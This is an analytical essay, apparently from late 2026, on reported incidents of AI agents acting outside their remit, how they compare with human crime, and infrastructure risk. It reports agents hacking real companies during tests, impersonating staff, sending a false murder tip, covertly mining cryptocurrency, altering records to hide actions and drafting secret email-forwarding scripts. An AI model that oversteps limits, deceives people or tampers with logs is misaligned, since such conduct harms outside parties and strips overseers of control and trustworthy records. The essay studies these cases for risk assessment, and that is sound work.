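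After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, left them connected to the internet.

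The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real and carried on.

Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the date as 2026. An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the target was real.

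Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That is fair for the research model and mostly fair for Mythos 5, but less so for Opus 4.7, because attacking the wrong target stops being a mistake if the model notices and continues. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is weak evidence of how prone the models are to such behavior, because most of the other runs may never have encountered a real target.

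In May, a similar mistake gave a Google Gemini model access to the open internet. Tribune Online reports that the model entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, gave agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Between 25 and 28 July it tested seven models on two hacking challenges, for a total of 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says that AISI found 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of the runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

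In the worst case, Mythos 5 used a fake identity and tried to get a software project's reviewers and their AI coding tools to run malicious code. When someone questioned its actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under another name, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The project's maintainer rejected the code. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

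This is better evidence of deception aimed at people than anything METR found at Hugging Face. But the legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. OpenAI said that the two actions by its model used the internet in ways the test's instructions prohibited, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's account. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI acknowledged its "evaluation design choices" had partly enabled the behaviour. The rate of misconduct, 8 per cent of runs, therefore describes models with a target to attack, few stated limits and weakened safeguards, and it would be a mistake to apply it to agents doing office work.

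### Agents with no orders to attack

In other cases, agents acted without authorization during work unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed. It tried and failed to break into the internal software service to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that four days later another agent, missing a scientific file, left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June was researching public spending.

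Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems from a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Nobody told the agents to hack anything, but on 20 October about 40 of them began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer. Some posed as Epoch staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site.

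Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The agents were told never to give up, which makes this a severe test. But managers often give people similar instructions, so an agent that takes them as permission to impersonate someone would be dangerous in an ordinary office.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Sending the false tip required no technical skill, and it could have led police to send armed officers to someone's home.

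The cryptocurrency case that Krueger described in March looks the most criminal, because the agent diverted computing power to make money. Its developers, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, were training it and reported that it had not been prompted to mine cryptocurrency. But nobody has shown that the agent had any use for the money. The website Machine reported another case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a public wiki. They used it to communicate, much as the agents in July used OpenAI's software service, except that the wiki belonged to someone else.

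OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November. After its working memory was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying that the behaviour "might be rooted in" training meant to help models resist hidden instructions from outsiders, but that it was uncertain.

### Crime, cheating or misconfiguration

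The table compares the main cases. "Unclear" means that public accounts don't settle the point.

| Case | Told to attack something? | Safeguards | Real harm | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Yes, but only a test program | Hacking filters off | Stolen credentials, code and data | A passing score |
| Claude and three organisations, from April | Yes, a fictional target | Filters off, safety training kept | Data and credentials taken, malicious code run on 15 systems | Completing the exercise |
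| Gemini and three companies, May | Unclear | Unclear | Unauthorised access | Unclear |
| AISI's tests, July | Yes, a fictional target | Some off | None known | Solving the challenge |
| Epoch AI's website, October | No, but told never to give up | Unclear | Repeated attempts to get in | Answers that didn't exist |
| Police tip, federal form and state website | Unclear, but told not to submit the form | Unclear | False report, data taken without payment | Unclear |
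| Cryptocurrency mining | No | Unclear | Diverted computing power | Unclear |
| Email-copying scripts | Unclear | Unclear | None, since the agent never ran them | Unclear |
| Summer Yue's mailbox at Meta | No, and told to ask first | Unclear | Deleted emails | Unclear |

Public reports of incidents involving AI agents often lack important details. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harmful things their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days.

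Misconfiguration explains most of Anthropic's July cases and probably the Gemini breaches in May. The models had orders to attack, and somebody had connected them to the wrong targets. But misconfiguration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was a real company.

The Hugging Face agents cheated by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A student who breaks into the examiner's office to see the marking scheme is guilty of burglary as well as cheating. Epoch AI's case is similar, although the agents there don't seem to have succeeded.

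The false murder tip and the fake identity in AISI's test look more like ordinary crime, because both involved lying to people outside the test. The mining resembles theft, but without a motive it could also be a side effect of training that nobody understands. Yue's mailbox looks more like a malfunction. A person who wrote a program like the email scripts and never ran it might not have committed a crime.

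### A warning, or careless tests of hacking skill

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also described it as a warning shot, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*. On this reading, the general pattern matters more than the details of the test. Agents met an obstacle and took a forbidden way round it, and training had rewarded them for similar behaviour. More capable agents would find more such routes. The spreadsheet agent's attempted break-in supports this view because it happened during ordinary clerical work.

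The other reading, close to LeCun's view, is that companies and a government institute tested offensive skill carelessly. Shepparton News says AISI's report shows "the lax state of safeguards" around such testing. OpenAI calls the July attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". In a preliminary experiment, it ran the same kind of test with the instructions and controls from its commercial coding product, and agents attacked outside infrastructure at less than 1 per cent of the original rate. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

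Careless testing largely explains how the agents reached Hugging Face and why they were so good at breaking in, but it explains the spreadsheet, the Medicare portal and the false tip less well. Those cases did far less damage, and several involved models in training or internal tests. There is now fairly strong evidence that some models will break rules to finish a job, but still little evidence that they often do so in finished products with the normal safeguards on.

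A quiet year would favour the second reading, provided that companies had to report incidents and customers were running many more agents than before.

The opposite conclusion would require a case with none of the mitigating circumstances present in July. Suppose a company gives a publicly released agent, with all its safeguards on, the job of matching invoices to payments, and one invoice is missing. The agent's instructions are to stay out of other firms' systems and to report anything it can't find. It acknowledges the rule in its reasoning, then breaks into the supplier's network anyway and damages the supplier's records to hide what it did.

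A single case like this could be a fluke, so independent investigators would have to repeat the job several hundred times on an isolated copy of both companies' systems, with the invoice missing in half the runs. The Decoder reports that METR already wants investigators to examine whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training caused its behaviour. If the agent kept breaking in when the invoice was missing and almost never did otherwise, investigators could rule out a hacking test, a disabled filter or an impossible order as the cause.

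## Whether an AI could cause serious harm through infrastructure

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal ran commands on web servers, which hold data and don't control machinery. To hurt people through a waterworks or a power grid, an agent would have to change what the physical equipment does or mislead the people who look after it. How hard that is depends heavily on the access the agent starts with.

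### From the office to the pump

A water utility usually keeps its office and control computers on separate networks. The office network is used for email, billing and the maintenance database. The control network links the servers that store the plant's readings and the screens operators use to watch the plant. It also connects to the lower-level controllers that work the pumps and valves. A firewall between the two networks should let readings out to the office without letting commands in.

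Some protections don't need a network. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the controller has sent. A separate chlorine monitor can cut the power to a dosing pump. Operators can run equipment by hand. The size of a pump and its chemical tank also limits how much harm the pump can do in an hour.

A thief in the office network could therefore steal every customer's bank details, but to poison anyone he would also have to get through the firewall and send the right controller a harmful command that neither the chlorine monitor nor an operator caught in time. The intruders at the Monterrey water utility never reached the controllers.

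Suppose a plant has four barriers and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others. An outsider would get through all four once in 10,000 attempts. Someone with an operator's login might bypass three of them and face only the safety device, which would fail one time in ten. Real barriers are less independent than this, because a utility that never changes its default passwords probably doesn't test its alarms either.

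Some utilities lack these barriers. The attackers of July 2026 found controllers on the open internet, so they had no office network or firewall to cross. Attackers can also tamper with safety devices that are computers, as happened at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. A relief valve with no network connection is much harder to defeat remotely.

Causing an outage takes less skill than causing lasting damage. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that unexpected traffic can upset industrial systems, so even a failed attack could interrupt service. An agent searching the network for a missing file might also interrupt service by accident. Utilities can often restart a stopped pump within hours, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year.

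The effects of an attack on one site also tend to stay local. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) cites a report that a cyberattack on a British power plant did not affect the country's wider power supply. The danger is greater if the same failure happens at many sites at once, which engineers call correlated failure. If a hundred utilities used copies of one agent, a single flaw could affect all of them in the same week, and neighbouring utilities might be unable to help each other.

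### What AI already controls

The best-documented recent deployment in transport is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the FAA uses to predict congestion in American airspace. It draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists study its output and send recommendations to a command centre, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to adopt them, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart. Davis writes in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not the generative AI behind chatbots and most AI agents.

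The table compares SMART with three other systems.

| System | Sector | Advises or acts | Main limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Air transport | Advises | Specialists, local managers and controllers |
| Document search at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, California | Power | Advises | Staff decide how to use what it finds |
| Automated sewer valves in South Bend, Indiana | Water | Acts | It can only move water around the sewers |
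| Waymo's driverless taxis | Road transport | Acts | Each vehicle controls only itself |

The two systems that act each do one narrow job. The sewer software, for example, can take only a few kinds of action. General-purpose agents can improvise far more, but companies have mostly given them documents, code and messages to work with. An agent that can improvise and also has an operator's login, like the one in the water utility example, is more worrying. Public descriptions of such arrangements are rare, though this may be partly because utilities publish little about their control systems.

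An AI adviser can also do harm if people approve its suggestions without checking them. SMART started work around Washington on 21 September and had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November. That is fewer than four a day, which a person can easily check. A national system might produce hundreds of suggestions a day, and a busy manager might start to approve anything that looked plausible.

Dave Riley, a retired controller, doesn't expect SMART to go rogue, because controllers will still be responsible for keeping planes a safe distance apart (WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026)). That is a good reason not to expect collisions, but a bad forecast could still strand many passengers. The controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in designing or testing the system. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to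 suspend SMART until the agency answered their questions about safety and training. House Democrats were still asking in late November (Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026)). Davis says officials described phased testing and staff training before the expansion.

### How far AI gets in simulated attacks

The UK's AISI has built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, to measure how far an AI agent can get in a multi-step attack. One range imitates a company's office network and has 32 steps, and another imitates an industrial site and has seven. In results that AISI published in March 2026, the best run completed 22 of the office steps, but no run completed more than three of the industrial ones. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both ranges in some of its attempts.

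These results show that an agent can, at least sometimes, carry out a long attack on an industrial network when someone tells it to. But the ranges had no defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The ranges were also simulations, so the results can't show whether a real relief valve would have opened.

The security company Frenos published a larger study in October 2026, with 16,980 tests. According to Yeni Safak, 13,884 of the tests concerned single decisions, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs. The best models' success rate of about 90 per cent comes only from the tests that asked for complete plans, where the top three models' rates ranged from 89.5 to 92.9 per cent.

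The other models did much worse. Sabin reports that three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of attempts. The best foreign model that anyone can download reached 36.2 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the best American one. Criminals can download foreign models too, so the low American figure is less reassuring than it looks. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a low score came from a lack of knowledge or a refusal to help.

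Frenos gave the models information about their targets that real attackers have to find for themselves, which can take months. Even a plan without the gaps that Frenos found may fail in practice. A 10-step plan works about 60 per cent of the time if each step works 95 per cent of the time, and about 11 per cent of the time if each step works 80 per cent of the time. An agent can retry a failed step, but only if the failure hasn't alerted anyone.

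Frenos may also have underestimated what the models can do. Its co-founder Harry Thomas told Axios that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have raised the scores. He has a commercial interest in making the threat sound serious, but his point is reasonable.

Practicing on a copy of a plant could help an attacker turn a plan into a successful attack. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, aiming to find weaknesses that defenders could fix. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says imitating the attacks took far less time than usual. An older paper from Georgetown University, *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, says the best attackers should benefit too, because simulating an attack first should reduce the number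 that fail. Utilities have an advantage in simulation because they know how their own plants work, while attackers have to guess.

None of these tests began with an agent that already had an operator's login and a job to do. Such an agent could stop a pump without breaking in, so measures of hacking skill probably understate what it could do.

### The day American air traffic stopped

On 10 November 2026 the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Three days later, radio and radar became unstable at 17 of them, and the FAA grounded flights nationwide. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that this disrupted travel for over 1.5 million passengers.

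*Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a theory that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, relayed on Fox News. An unnamed contact had suggested to him that superintelligence might be the cause, because programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm older systems. Such a failure would be an accident rather than a crime. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that there had been no cyberattack, and he called that week's outages at the FAA, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase unrelated.

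By early December the official account had become much more detailed. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports testimony from FAA head Bryan Bedford. On 21 October a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line prevented him from configuring the router properly. Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

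The flood came to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. A modern web server could handle that easily, but some of the FAA's equipment is decades old.

The companies disagree about whose fault this was. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two makes of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, says L3Harris put the other routers in the wrong part of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on. The maker of those other routers says they worked as L3Harris had configured them to (Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*). None of these explanations involves AI. Bedford had also said in November that investigators had found no evidence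 of anything related to AI (CBS News, relayed in Iseminger's *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause*, 2026).

The case against SMART rests on timing, which is weak evidence here. The router trouble began nearly three weeks before SMART went nationwide. SMART recommends routes and departure times to people, and nobody has said it plays any part in configuring routers. A router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor caused a similar failure in 2009, long before SMART existed. On the day SMART first went into service in September, a railway construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Some people would probably have blamed SMART for that pause too if nobody had found the cut cable.

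AI might still have contributed indirectly. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, suggests that organisations afraid of AI hackers are rushing to update their networks and making mistakes, and that others have used AI as an excuse to lay off experienced staff. Both could be true in general. But Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, gave a much more ordinary reason for the work in El Dorado. He said L3Harris was replacing the line there because the old copper connection was due to be discontinued (MeriTalk, *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

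Whatever the cause, the failure shows how much one badly configured device can disrupt and how a fallback can limit the harm. Planes already in the air kept landing safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked and the FAA had stopped new departures. The financial harm may still have been large. If each disrupted passenger lost an average of $670 in time and expenses (an invented figure), the total would be about $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. An AI could therefore do very serious economic harm without defeating any safety device.

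### Which records would show an AI's part

Gary Marcus has the same suspicion as Mullin's contact and told Fortune he doubted companies were being fully candid about the outages. He is right that a company's word isn't enough, but evidence that should exist could settle the FAA case. The table lists the most useful records and what each might show.

| Record | Points to the technician | Points to an AI |
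|---|---|---|
| History of the router's settings | He made the change from his own account while on site | A software account made it, or he wasn't connected at the time |
| Logs of any AI tools in use | There were none, or he ignored them | A model suggested or entered the settings |
| Network traffic from the first minutes | The flood began at the new router after his change | The flood followed commands from a computer running AI |
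| Reconstruction in a laboratory | The same routers and faulty line produce a flood without AI | The flood occurs only when investigators add the AI's commands |

Even a result in the right-hand column might only mean that a technician followed bad advice from a chatbot. To call it a rogue act, investigators would also need the same evidence as for the forged pump inspection about what the agent was told to do and what it knew.

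The FAA and L3Harris were already examining the equipment in a Florida laboratory in mid-November, so they may be able to attempt a reconstruction. Duffy told senators on 2 December, "I can't get the logs because they own it." But L3Harris says it gave the FAA full access and that officials began reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Bedford said the FAA hadn't been able to interview the technician. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it.

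An operator that plans to use AI agents should keep a copy of the logs where neither the contractor nor the agent can change it, because an agent may tamper with the logs, as Mythos 5 did with its records in AISI's July tests. The operator should also give each agent its own account, because an agent that uses an engineer's login leaves records that look like the engineer's work.

Microsoft traced its outage partly to a bug it had unknowingly introduced in July, and said AI agents weren't involved. An FBI official traced the JPMorgan Chase outage to a software release earlier the same day. In both cases, the code's history should show whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty lines. If a model did, AI would have helped cause an outage in November even if no agent did anything that month.

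### Rules for operators

In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. They advise operators to use AI only when it offers a clear benefit, and to prefer designs that send data out of the control network over designs that let an AI system reach into it. People should remain responsible for safety and shouldn't leave safety decisions to a language model. Operators should also be able to run the plant without the AI, so staff have to keep practising the manual skills they would need.

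Under these rules, the water utility's scheduling agent would receive a copy of the sensor logs and propose a maintenance plan, but it would not have an operator's login. The utility would still need countersignatures to guard against forged inspections.

Most of these precautions work against people as well, as the table shows.

| Measure | Rogue AI agent | Human insider | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
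| Permissions limited to the job | Helps | Helps | Helps if he has stolen a login |
| A second person approves risky changes | Helps if that person really checks | Helps unless the two collude | Helps if he has stolen one login |
| Safety devices with no network connection | Helps | Helps unless he can reach them on site | Helps |
| Manual operation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
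| Controllers off the internet | Does little if the agent works inside | Does little | Helps a lot |
| Background checks | No use | Helps | No use |
| Rules that always stay in the agent's context | Helps | No use | May help if he tries to misuse the agent |

The first four measures are the best value because a utility doesn't have to guess who will attack it, and they would be worth paying for even if no AI agent ever went rogue. Frenos similarly recommends stronger network separation, tighter limits on remote access and closer monitoring. It adds that operators should check whether an AI system could get past the login process by deceiving staff.

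Each of these measures can fail in practice. When a telecommunications failure closed the two main Dallas airports for about five hours in September 2025, the FAA said L3Harris had not made sure the backup links worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. In the 2009 failure, a system that should have warned engineers about overloaded routers didn't work. Manual operation also needs enough people, and the FAA is thousands of controllers short, so it would struggle to replace an automated system at short notice.

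Human approval is probably the easiest protection to lose without noticing. If an agent proposes 300 changes a day and a careful check takes four minutes, checking them all would take 20 hours. A single reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have to skip most of them or only glance at each. A utility could avoid this by requiring approval only for the few changes that could hurt someone, but it would have to identify those changes correctly and would probably miss some.

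### A test on a real plant

Testing whether an AI could cause serious harm through infrastructure requires a plant that researchers can safely damage. They could build a small water treatment plant with real controllers, pumps and safety devices, but with no outside connections and nobody drinking the water. Operators would run it in normal shifts without knowing when an attack was coming.

Researchers would then order an agent to do as much damage as it could. It would start some runs outside the network, some with an office login and some with an operator's login. A team of human experts would make the same attempts with the same access and time. Researchers would record how often the agent and the team each cut off the water, produced a dangerous dose or destroyed equipment, and which barrier stopped each failed attempt. Because the agent would be following orders, the results would measure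 its ability to cause harm but not how likely it is to attack on its own.

They would have to repeat the test for new models, since models had not solved a seven-step industrial attack as of AISI's March report but could by its May report. If an agent with an operator's login could often stop the water but never got a dangerous dose past the chlorine monitor, a utility could weigh the savings from using an agent against an occasional outage. If the dangerous dose did get through, nobody should give an agent that login until engineers had fixed the monitor, and the utility should also worry about the human operators who already have the login.

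## How large the AI risk is beside human crime

A water utility has one budget for guarding against corrupt employees, foreign hackers and its own AI agents, so it needs a way to compare them. The usual measure is expected harm, the damage each would do in an average year:

*expected harm = actors with access × chance that each offends × chance of success × damage per success*

The second term is propensity, which both people and machines have. Bengio and colleagues break down loss of control in a similar way. They define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and say it depends on what the systems can do, whether they tend to use those abilities harmfully, and what people connect them to.

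Suppose a country has 10,000 control room operators, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting sabotage in a given year. Half of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. The country also has 1,000 AI agents with the same logins, the same success rate and the same damage per success, but an agent's yearly chance of attempting sabotage could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The agents' expected harm could therefore be anywhere from $10,000 to $10 million a year. These numbers are invented, but real estimates have the same problem, because an error in any one term changes the answer in proportion.

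### Which terms have data

| Term | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actors with access | Employers can count staff, but nobody can count outside attackers | Operators could count them, but publish little |
| Chance that each offends | Rough estimates from cases that came to light | Mostly guesses |
| Chance of success | Some data, especially on physical attacks | Simulated attacks |
| Damage per success | Decades of cases | A few break-ins, and no confirmed physical damage |

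The largest published figure for human crime is one of the least useful for this comparison. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints for 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, including more than $6.5 billion from investment fraud. The total excludes losses that victims didn't report, and we can learn little from pension fraud about who might tamper with a dosing pump.

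Figures on insiders are more relevant. In a 2023 survey of 309 organisations, the Ponemon Institute, a research company, counted 7,343 insider incidents and classed about a quarter of them as malicious, or roughly six per organisation. But Ponemon included only organisations that had suffered at least one serious insider incident, so this average is too high for organisations in general. Most of the incidents involved data rather than machinery.

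In 2023, the industry body that collects security reports from North American utilities received roughly 2,800 reports of gunfire, vandalism and other physical incidents affecting the power grid. About 3 per cent of them disrupted the power supply. This gives a rough value for the third term, although some of the culprits were probably copper thieves who did not intend to cause a blackout. The second term is still missing, because nobody knows how many people considered shooting at a substation but did not do it.

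The estimate of risk from human crime is less certain than it looks. But human crime has caused damage for decades, so a utility or an insurer can estimate next year's losses from past ones without knowing each term separately. No such record exists for AI agents with an operator's login.

### The missing denominator

Calculating a rate from Manifold Security's list of 59 AI agent incidents requires knowing how long agents were running. The rate would be about one incident every 17,000 hours if they ran for a million hours in total, or one every 17 million hours if they ran for a billion. Companies sometimes publish incidents but rarely report how long their agents ran.

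OpenAI began to disclose more in September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one, a model in training passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said the reports weren't a complete list of known cases and shouldn't be taken as evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

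Outside researchers have the same difficulty. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies theories of human crime to 18 AI incidents but does not estimate how often such incidents happen, because an incident entered the record only if an agent visibly broke a rule and somebody disclosed it. Police statistics similarly miss crimes that nobody reports. Criminologists partly fill that gap by asking random samples of people whether they have been victims of crime, but nobody runs an equivalent survey for AI agents.

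*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which attempts to track incidents through public posts, reports that distinct misalignment incidents rose from an average of 0.21 per cent of scheming-related reports in the first month to 0.61 per cent in the last. In one incident, Claude wrote itself a fake prompt that authorised a deployment. The near-tripling can mislead because it is measured against reports rather than use. Agents may have behaved worse, or users may have become better at describing what went wrong.

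*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, so it can measure how often the agents failed. The rate of misalignment per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Most of the failures, such as misreading the developer's intention, writing faulty code and doing more than the developer had asked, were nothing like crimes. One category, agents' inaccurate reports about their own work, is at least related to the forged pump inspection.

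The closest thing to a developer's own rate comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitoring system checked tens of millions of records of the agents' work in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest alert, which is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

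If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts occurred at most once in 20,000 trajectories. By the rule for clean test runs, zero severe cases in 20 million would put the true rate below about one in 6.7 million, but only if the cases are independent and the monitor detects every severe one. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, though it tests the monitor only against misconduct that people also noticed. The figures also come from coding, whereas OpenAI's worst known incident happened in a hacking test.

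Other published rates range from one in 23,500 in Anthropic's cybersecurity test runs to one in 12 in AISI's. Neither was measured on agents doing maintenance paperwork. Developers could make much better estimates possible by publishing how many hours their agents run, broken down by the access each agent had and whether its safeguards were on. Airlines already report accidents per million flights, which is a better measure of safety than the number of crashes alone.

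### Ten thousand employees and ten thousand copies

Even a perfect estimate of the average would not show how failures cluster. Suppose 10,000 employees each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of committing sabotage in a given year, and 10,000 copies of one AI model share a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a common flaw makes them all fail together. Both groups average one failure a year. The table adds a third case, with ten models that fail independently of one another and 1,000 copies of each. All the numbers are invented.

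| | 10,000 employees | 10,000 copies of one model | Ten models, 1,000 copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of any failure in a year | 63% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Size of a bad year | Five or more failures, about once in 270 years | 10,000 failures | 1,000 failures, or very rarely more |
| Chance of ten years with no failure | About 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

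The bottom row shows why a good record is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a workforce. If 10,000 employees went ten years without a single act of sabotage, their employer could be confident that the yearly chance per employee was well below 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 copies of one model, the employer should expect a clean decade even if the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000. The copies would have worked for 100,000 agent-years, but a flaw that affects them all at once would have had only ten yearly trials.

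Clustering can also raise the expected harm. Suppose utilities can send crews to help each other with up to 1,000 failures at once. Each of those failures does 1 unit of harm, and each failure beyond them does 10 because no crews are left to help. The employees never get near the limit, so they cause 1 unit of harm a year on average. The single model fails once in 10,000 years, but its 10,000 simultaneous failures then cause 1,000 + 9,000 × 10 = 91,000 units, or 9.1 a year on average. Splitting the work among ten independent models lowers the average to about 1.

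In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, without any AI agent going wrong. Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* cites the outage as a sign of how much depends on a few providers.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. Copies of a model do different things in different situations, but nearly all the agents that had spent hours on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that misalignment also clusters in ordinary work. The chance that a session contained some misalignment was 52 per cent if the previous session in the same project had, and 34 per cent if it had not. A difficult project could explain that as easily as a flaw in the model. Bengio and colleagues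 wrote in February that evidence on correlated failures among AI agents was still limited.

People don't always act independently either. The attackers who hit more than 30 Minnesota water systems in two days were probably acting together, and they exploited weaknesses that many of the utilities shared.

Buying agents from several companies helps only if the agents don't have the same flaw. They may, because developers train their models on much of the same text and often by similar methods, and the agents at Hugging Face ran on two different models. Limiting what each copy can do is more dependable. If limits on permissions cut the damage from each failure to a hundredth, 10,000 simultaneous failures do no more damage than 100 did before. Installing a new model at a few sites first would also catch a flaw that appears quickly, but not one that appears only when a crew is missing at the end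 of a quarter.

### How far the experts differ

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They report that some experts find it implausible and others think it could end in human extinction. They judged that the systems of early 2026 posed no immediate risk of it, mainly because agents couldn't yet work independently for long enough or reliably evade attempts to stop them. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later makes agents look closer to having those abilities, but it doesn't refute the judgment, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days.

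The October review by Uuk and colleagues gives no probability either, because its rating of "weakly plausible" grades only the evidence. The evidence received only that rating even though they suspect their selection of studies favoured striking positive results. They advise regulators not to divert resources from dangers with better evidence, but add that a risk with complicated causes may look less well supported than a simple one that is no more dangerous.

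Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is similar but has no time limit. Neither figure is based on counted events, and neither can be used in the formula for a waterworks, because human extinction is a different event from a poisoned reservoir.

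In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei objects to assigning AI a single, fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice," because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He is right that precautions change the odds, but people still have to estimate the odds under each policy to know which precautions are worth taking.

### Amodei's botnet

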